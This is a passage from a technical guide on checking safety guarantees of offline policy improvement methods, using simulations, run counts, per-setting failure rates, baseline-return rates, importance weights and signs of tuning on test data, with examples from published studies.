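A stricter δ alone has only a limited benefit, because it also rejects most of the safe candidates. Extra data would help more than it does in the table if the unsafe candidates were well over the limit, because they would pass less often as the data grew. Better candidates make the largest difference here, so the hospital should also ask how the developer found the candidate and how many earlier ones failed.

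### Simulating the whole procedure

A proof applies to the procedure as written, but developers often run something slightly different. The best check is to run the actual procedure many times, from splitting the data to returning the fallback, in a simulator where the true reward and cost of every policy are known.

The candidates in these runs should be only slightly worse than the guarantee allows, because even a faulty test rejects much worse ones. The table compares a sound test at δ = 0.05 with a faulty test that uses half the correct margin. Distance is how far the candidate's true value lies beyond the limit, in standard errors of the estimate.

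| Distance beyond the limit | Sound test passes it | Faulty test passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

With candidates two standard errors beyond the limit, a hundred runs would probably show no failures for either test.

In a full run the search picks the candidate, so the tester can't set how far it is from the limit. The tester can, however, design the environment so that every alternative to the baseline is slightly worse, as Cho, Kallus and colleagues did. For a joint guarantee, the alternatives should narrowly break one limit and be far better on everything else, because the other tests then rarely reject the candidate. This takes a separate environment for each objective. For instance, the alternatives could earn much more reward at slightly too high a cost in one environment, and have a much lower cost but earn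 slightly too little reward in another.

### How many runs are enough

If a procedure failed 10 percent of the time, it would get through 29 runs without a failure with probability 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. So 29 runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 10 percent. Showing a rate below 5 percent takes 59 runs, and any failures raise these numbers:

| Failures seen | Runs to show a rate below 10% | Runs to show a rate below 5% |
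|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs after each failure until the count fits the table gives the procedure several chances to pass.

The 30 failure-free runs that Chittepu and colleagues report just reach the first figure, though their test never rejected a candidate.

These numbers suit a procedure that fails much less often than δ. A sound test whose candidates are exactly at the limit fails 5 percent of the time by design, so it would complete 59 runs without a failure only about once in twenty tries. For such candidates, it is better to do many runs and check whether the number of failures is consistent with δ. In 1,000 runs, a sound test should produce about 50 failures and has less than a 5 percent chance of producing 63 or more. The faulty test in the earlier table would produce about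 205.

Cho, Kallus and colleagues used 500 runs at each of 20 error limits from 0.01 to 0.2. At a limit of 0.05, 500 runs are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 2 percentage points. But they give the number of records per run as 12,000 in the text and 2,000 in the plot caption. The discrepancy matters because their guarantee is approximate for any finite log, and the approximation is usually worse for smaller logs. A hospital with 2,000 records should repeat the simulation at that size.

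### When an average hides a failure

Developers often report one failure rate averaged over many settings, such as different baselines or amounts of noise. With δ = 0.1, suppose a procedure fails in 2 percent of runs in nine settings and 30 percent in three others. The average is 9 percent, below the promised 10 percent, but a user in one of the three bad settings faces three times the promised risk. The highest failure rate in any setting is a better check. Cho, Kallus and colleagues likewise define safety by the worst case among all distributions that fit their assumptions.

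In their grid-world study, Satija and colleagues average their headline rates over 12 combinations of user weights and baseline quality. They also plot each combination separately, with a line at δ, and anyone who relies on the average should look at these plots.

Each of those plots rests on only 100 grids, so some will look bad by chance. If the true rate were exactly 10 percent in all 12 combinations, at least one would show 15 or more failures about 60 percent of the time. Twenty or more failures in one combination would be strong evidence of a real problem. If the worst combination has 15 to 19 failures, the tester can rerun it on new random grids and use only the new results.

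The same caution applies to the abstention simulations of Sawarni and colleagues, which had only 100 runs in each setting. A setting with 5 failures matches their 5 percent limit, but its true failure rate could be as high as 10 percent.

### How often the procedure keeps the baseline

Because a procedure that always returns the baseline never fails, the developer should report how often the procedure did so in the runs that gave the failure rate. Sometimes a little arithmetic shows that it always will. In one of Cho, Kallus and colleagues' simulations, the best cut-off improves the average outcome by 0.5. They included a version of high-confidence policy improvement with a Hoeffding-type margin of

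66 · √(2 ln(1/γ)/n)

where 66 is their allowance for the spread of a single record. At γ = 0.05, the margin stays above 0.5 until the test set has about 104,000 records. With fewer, even the best cut-off would usually fail, which is why this version found no improvements.

The limit on the share of unsafe policies among the new ones deployed also depends on how often the method returns to the baseline. If the guarantee holds at level δ, at most a share δ of all uses deploy an unsafe policy. If a share p of all uses deploy a new policy, then over many uses at most δ/p of those policies are unsafe. In the example with 1,000 candidates, p was 0.075, so the limit is 0.05/0.075 = 67 percent, close to the actual 60 percent. With p = 0.5, the limit is 10 percent. If p is no higher than δ, every new policy deployed could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

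Developers usually have p in their records, but nobody knows the share of unsafe candidates. The limit assumes that the test works as claimed, so a high pass rate is reassuring only after the simulations have confirmed δ.

Sawarni and colleagues report how often a method returns a worse policy (a mistake), how often it returns a strictly better one (an improvement), and the gain in value. Apart from ties, the remaining runs return to the baseline. Sawarni and colleagues compare gains only among accepted policies, whereas Cho, Kallus and colleagues average over all runs, so a return to the baseline counts as zero gain.

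These two averages can rank methods differently. Suppose one method deploys a new policy in 10 percent of runs with an average gain of 2.0, and another does so in 60 percent of runs with an average gain of 0.8. The first has the higher average gain among accepted policies, but the second has the higher average gain over all runs, 0.48 compared with 0.20.

The error rate and the rate of improvement should come from different environments, because a procedure can only make mistakes where bad alternatives exist and can only improve where good ones do. Both tests should use the same δ and the same number of records. Otherwise a developer could show safety with a strict setting and usefulness with a loose one.

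### Signs of trouble

A reader can find some faults without rerunning anything. An average importance weight far from 1 suggests missing evidence, but an average of exactly 1 doesn't rule out problems. Suppose 995 patient records have a weight of 0.5 and 5 have a weight of 100.5. The average is 1, but the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is only about 20. If the five patients with large weights happened to do well, the candidate policy will look excellent.

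Tuning is harder to see. In the sepsis study, Satija and colleagues chose their settings on validation patients, and for H-OPT, the method with a held-out test, those settings included δ. They also published tables of how each setting performed on the test patients. The tables are useful for research, but a hospital that picked its settings from them would need new patients for its own test. If a developer adjusts δ until the results look good, δ no longer describes a chance of failure.

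Some reuse of data is harmless. The method of Cho, Kallus and colleagues tests several cut-offs, then uses all the records, including those used for tuning, to choose among the cut-offs that passed. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the margin covers all the tested cut-offs at once.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| ε or δ changes from one reported result to the next | The developer tuned the settings on test data | One run with fixed settings on unused records |
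| The baseline's performance appears as a single number with no margin | The developer treated the comparator as exact | A test of the paired difference |
| Removing the ten records with the largest weights reverses the decision | A few very large importance weights dominate the estimate | The effective sample size, and a candidate closer to the baseline |
| The certified cost falls, but complaints or a second measure of harm don't | The cost signal misses the harm | Human review of a random sample of outcomes |
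| The simulations show no failures and no rejected candidates | The candidates were never near the limit | Runs with candidates slightly beyond it |
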